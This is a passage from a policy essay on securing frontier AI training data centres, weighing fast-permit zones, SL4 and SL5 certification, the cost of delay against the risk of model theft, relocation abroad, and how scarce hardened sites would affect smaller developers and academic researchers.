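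Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that companies should be willing to pay at least double US electricity prices to open a year sooner, which suggests that speed could be a strong inducement. If the zone saved a developer a year, worth roughly $540 million for each 100 megawatts, the developer could pay for substantial extra protection and still gain overall. They too recommend faster reviews for projects that meet public conditions, but oppose subsidies because the industry is already lucrative. A zone that offered quick permits and charged the full cost of power would fit their advice better than one with cheap loans.

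The bargain depends on the government shortening the wait. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the proposal, Datta mentions the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which took a decade to approve. Faster permits also would not make more turbines available, and the Institute for Progress reports that the world's largest turbine manufacturer has sold out beyond 2030. Federal land offers limited help. Most of the sites examined in RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), including 17 owned by the Energy Department, had only moderate potential.

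Fist would speed up construction partly by using emergency powers to shorten or avoid environmental reviews, so neighbours could lose the chance to challenge a large power plant before it is built. A zone would also put a lot of computing in one place, making it a more attractive target for sabotage.

The proposal is also weaker than a mandate because a developer that already has land and power can refuse the offer, and because the security commitments are not tied to a particular level. A developer might also take the quick permits and then neglect its promises. The government could prevent this by releasing loans in stages and by letting a site train sensitive models only after it earned an SL4 certificate. Combining the two seems better than choosing one, because the mandate would cover developers that refuse the offer and the zones would produce the buildings that make the mandate workable.

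### Delay, foreign rivals and relocation

Salvador considers regulatory overhead a "deep" challenge, because officials may be unable to reduce it enough without making their decisions less reliable. He expects practice to help. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the number of approved drugs rose. But an 11-month review would still take about as long as the longest lead in frontier AI. Certifying sites in advance would avoid part of that delay.

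The delay would harm the national lead for certain, whereas a theft might never happen. Suppose the United States leads a rival by six months, and the theft of a model would wipe out that lead. If hardening cuts the chance of theft from 40 to 10 per cent, it saves an average of:

0.30 × 6 months = 1.8 months

On these invented figures, hardening helps the national lead only if it delays the model by less than 1.8 months. A regulator could accept a longer delay if a thief would also use the model to cause serious harm, or would probably steal the next model too. Critics who expect few thefts, or who believe rivals can soon build similar models themselves, would accept only a shorter delay. Calculating building costs alone can't resolve this disagreement.

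Higher costs could also lead companies to build data centres abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries by the value of a new data centre, behind the United Arab Emirates. If US projects took a year longer, the country would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. This only partly supports the objection, because the ranking concerns general AI data centres, while a tiered scheme would slow a few training sites. The ranking also leaves out the war with Iran, and a prolonged conflict would put the Emirates sixth.

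The rule's legal design matters more than the ranking. If the rule covered only buildings in the United States, an American developer could avoid it by training overseas. If it instead required the developer to use a certified site wherever it trained, moving overseas would bring little benefit and add legal and physical risks. The rule would still not cover foreign developers. The Institute for Progress adds that companies building abroad risk new US export controls on their chips, and that American sites have better access to skilled engineers.

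### Who gets to use the best sites

Salvador calls the burden on small and new firms "shallow". He expects few small companies to train models large enough to need approval, since a single frontier run might cost $1 billion by 2027. He says new entrants at that level usually have rich investors, and gives the example of xAI, which was worth $24 billion in May 2024. He suggests subsidies and more attention from officials for firms that need help. Industry fees could pay for both, as they do for about half of the Food and Drug Administration's work on medical product safety.

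This argument is convincing where the obstacle is paperwork or the price of an inspection, but much less so if only a few data centres can reach the top tier. Subsidised developers would then be bidding against each other for the same few sites, and the subsidies would mostly raise the price.

In this example, four developers each need an SL5 site for a 90-day training run, but only one site qualifies, and it can host one full-size run at a time. Clearing the old model and checking the new arrangements takes ten days between runs. The table shows the day each developer's first run ends.

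| Arrangement | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Developer D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one run each in turn | 90 | 190 | 290 | 390 | 240 |
| One site, owned by A, which takes every other slot | 90 | 190 | 390 | 590 | 315 |
| One site, divided equally | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Two sites, one run each in turn | 90 | 90 | 190 | 190 | 140 |

In the ordinary queue, Developer D waits 300 days to start, so its model might be nearly out of date before training begins. If A owns the site and takes every other slot, D waits 500 days. Dividing the chips equally treats the developers alike, but three of the four finish later than they would in the queue because each run takes four times as long. It also puts the weights of four competitors in the same building at once.

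The queue would also grow by 35 days each year, because four developers that each train once a year need 400 days of site time, including changeovers. A second site would stop this growth and cut the average wait before training from 150 days to 50. Real developers might train less often or do smaller runs, but they would also want the site for experiments and tests.

The owner of a hardened site could gain a large advantage without breaking any rule, by reserving the best dates for itself, charging competitors high prices and learning when they plan to train. A new company might reasonably hesitate to put its most valuable files in a rival's building. Mitch and colleagues warn more generally that strict standards may favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market.

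A regulator could require owners to rent out a share of their top-tier capacity on equal terms, with a separate company running the site. The government could also build a shared site, as Nevo proposes, and allocate places by danger and urgency instead of price. Either approach would need rules for developers who miss their dates, since one late run would delay everyone behind it. Until several such sites exist, the burden on entrants at the top tier looks closer to "deep" than "shallow", though Salvador's judgement still seems right for the lower tiers.

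Academic researchers would rarely need a hardened site for their own training, because few can afford a covered run. The rules would affect them if the regulator lowered the compute threshold too far, or if they wanted to study the weights of a leading model. A university could not keep an SL5 model's weights on its own computers, so its researchers would have to work in a protected area under escort. The regulator could reserve some supervised time at each site for outside research, and exempt small academic runs unless there was specific evidence of danger.
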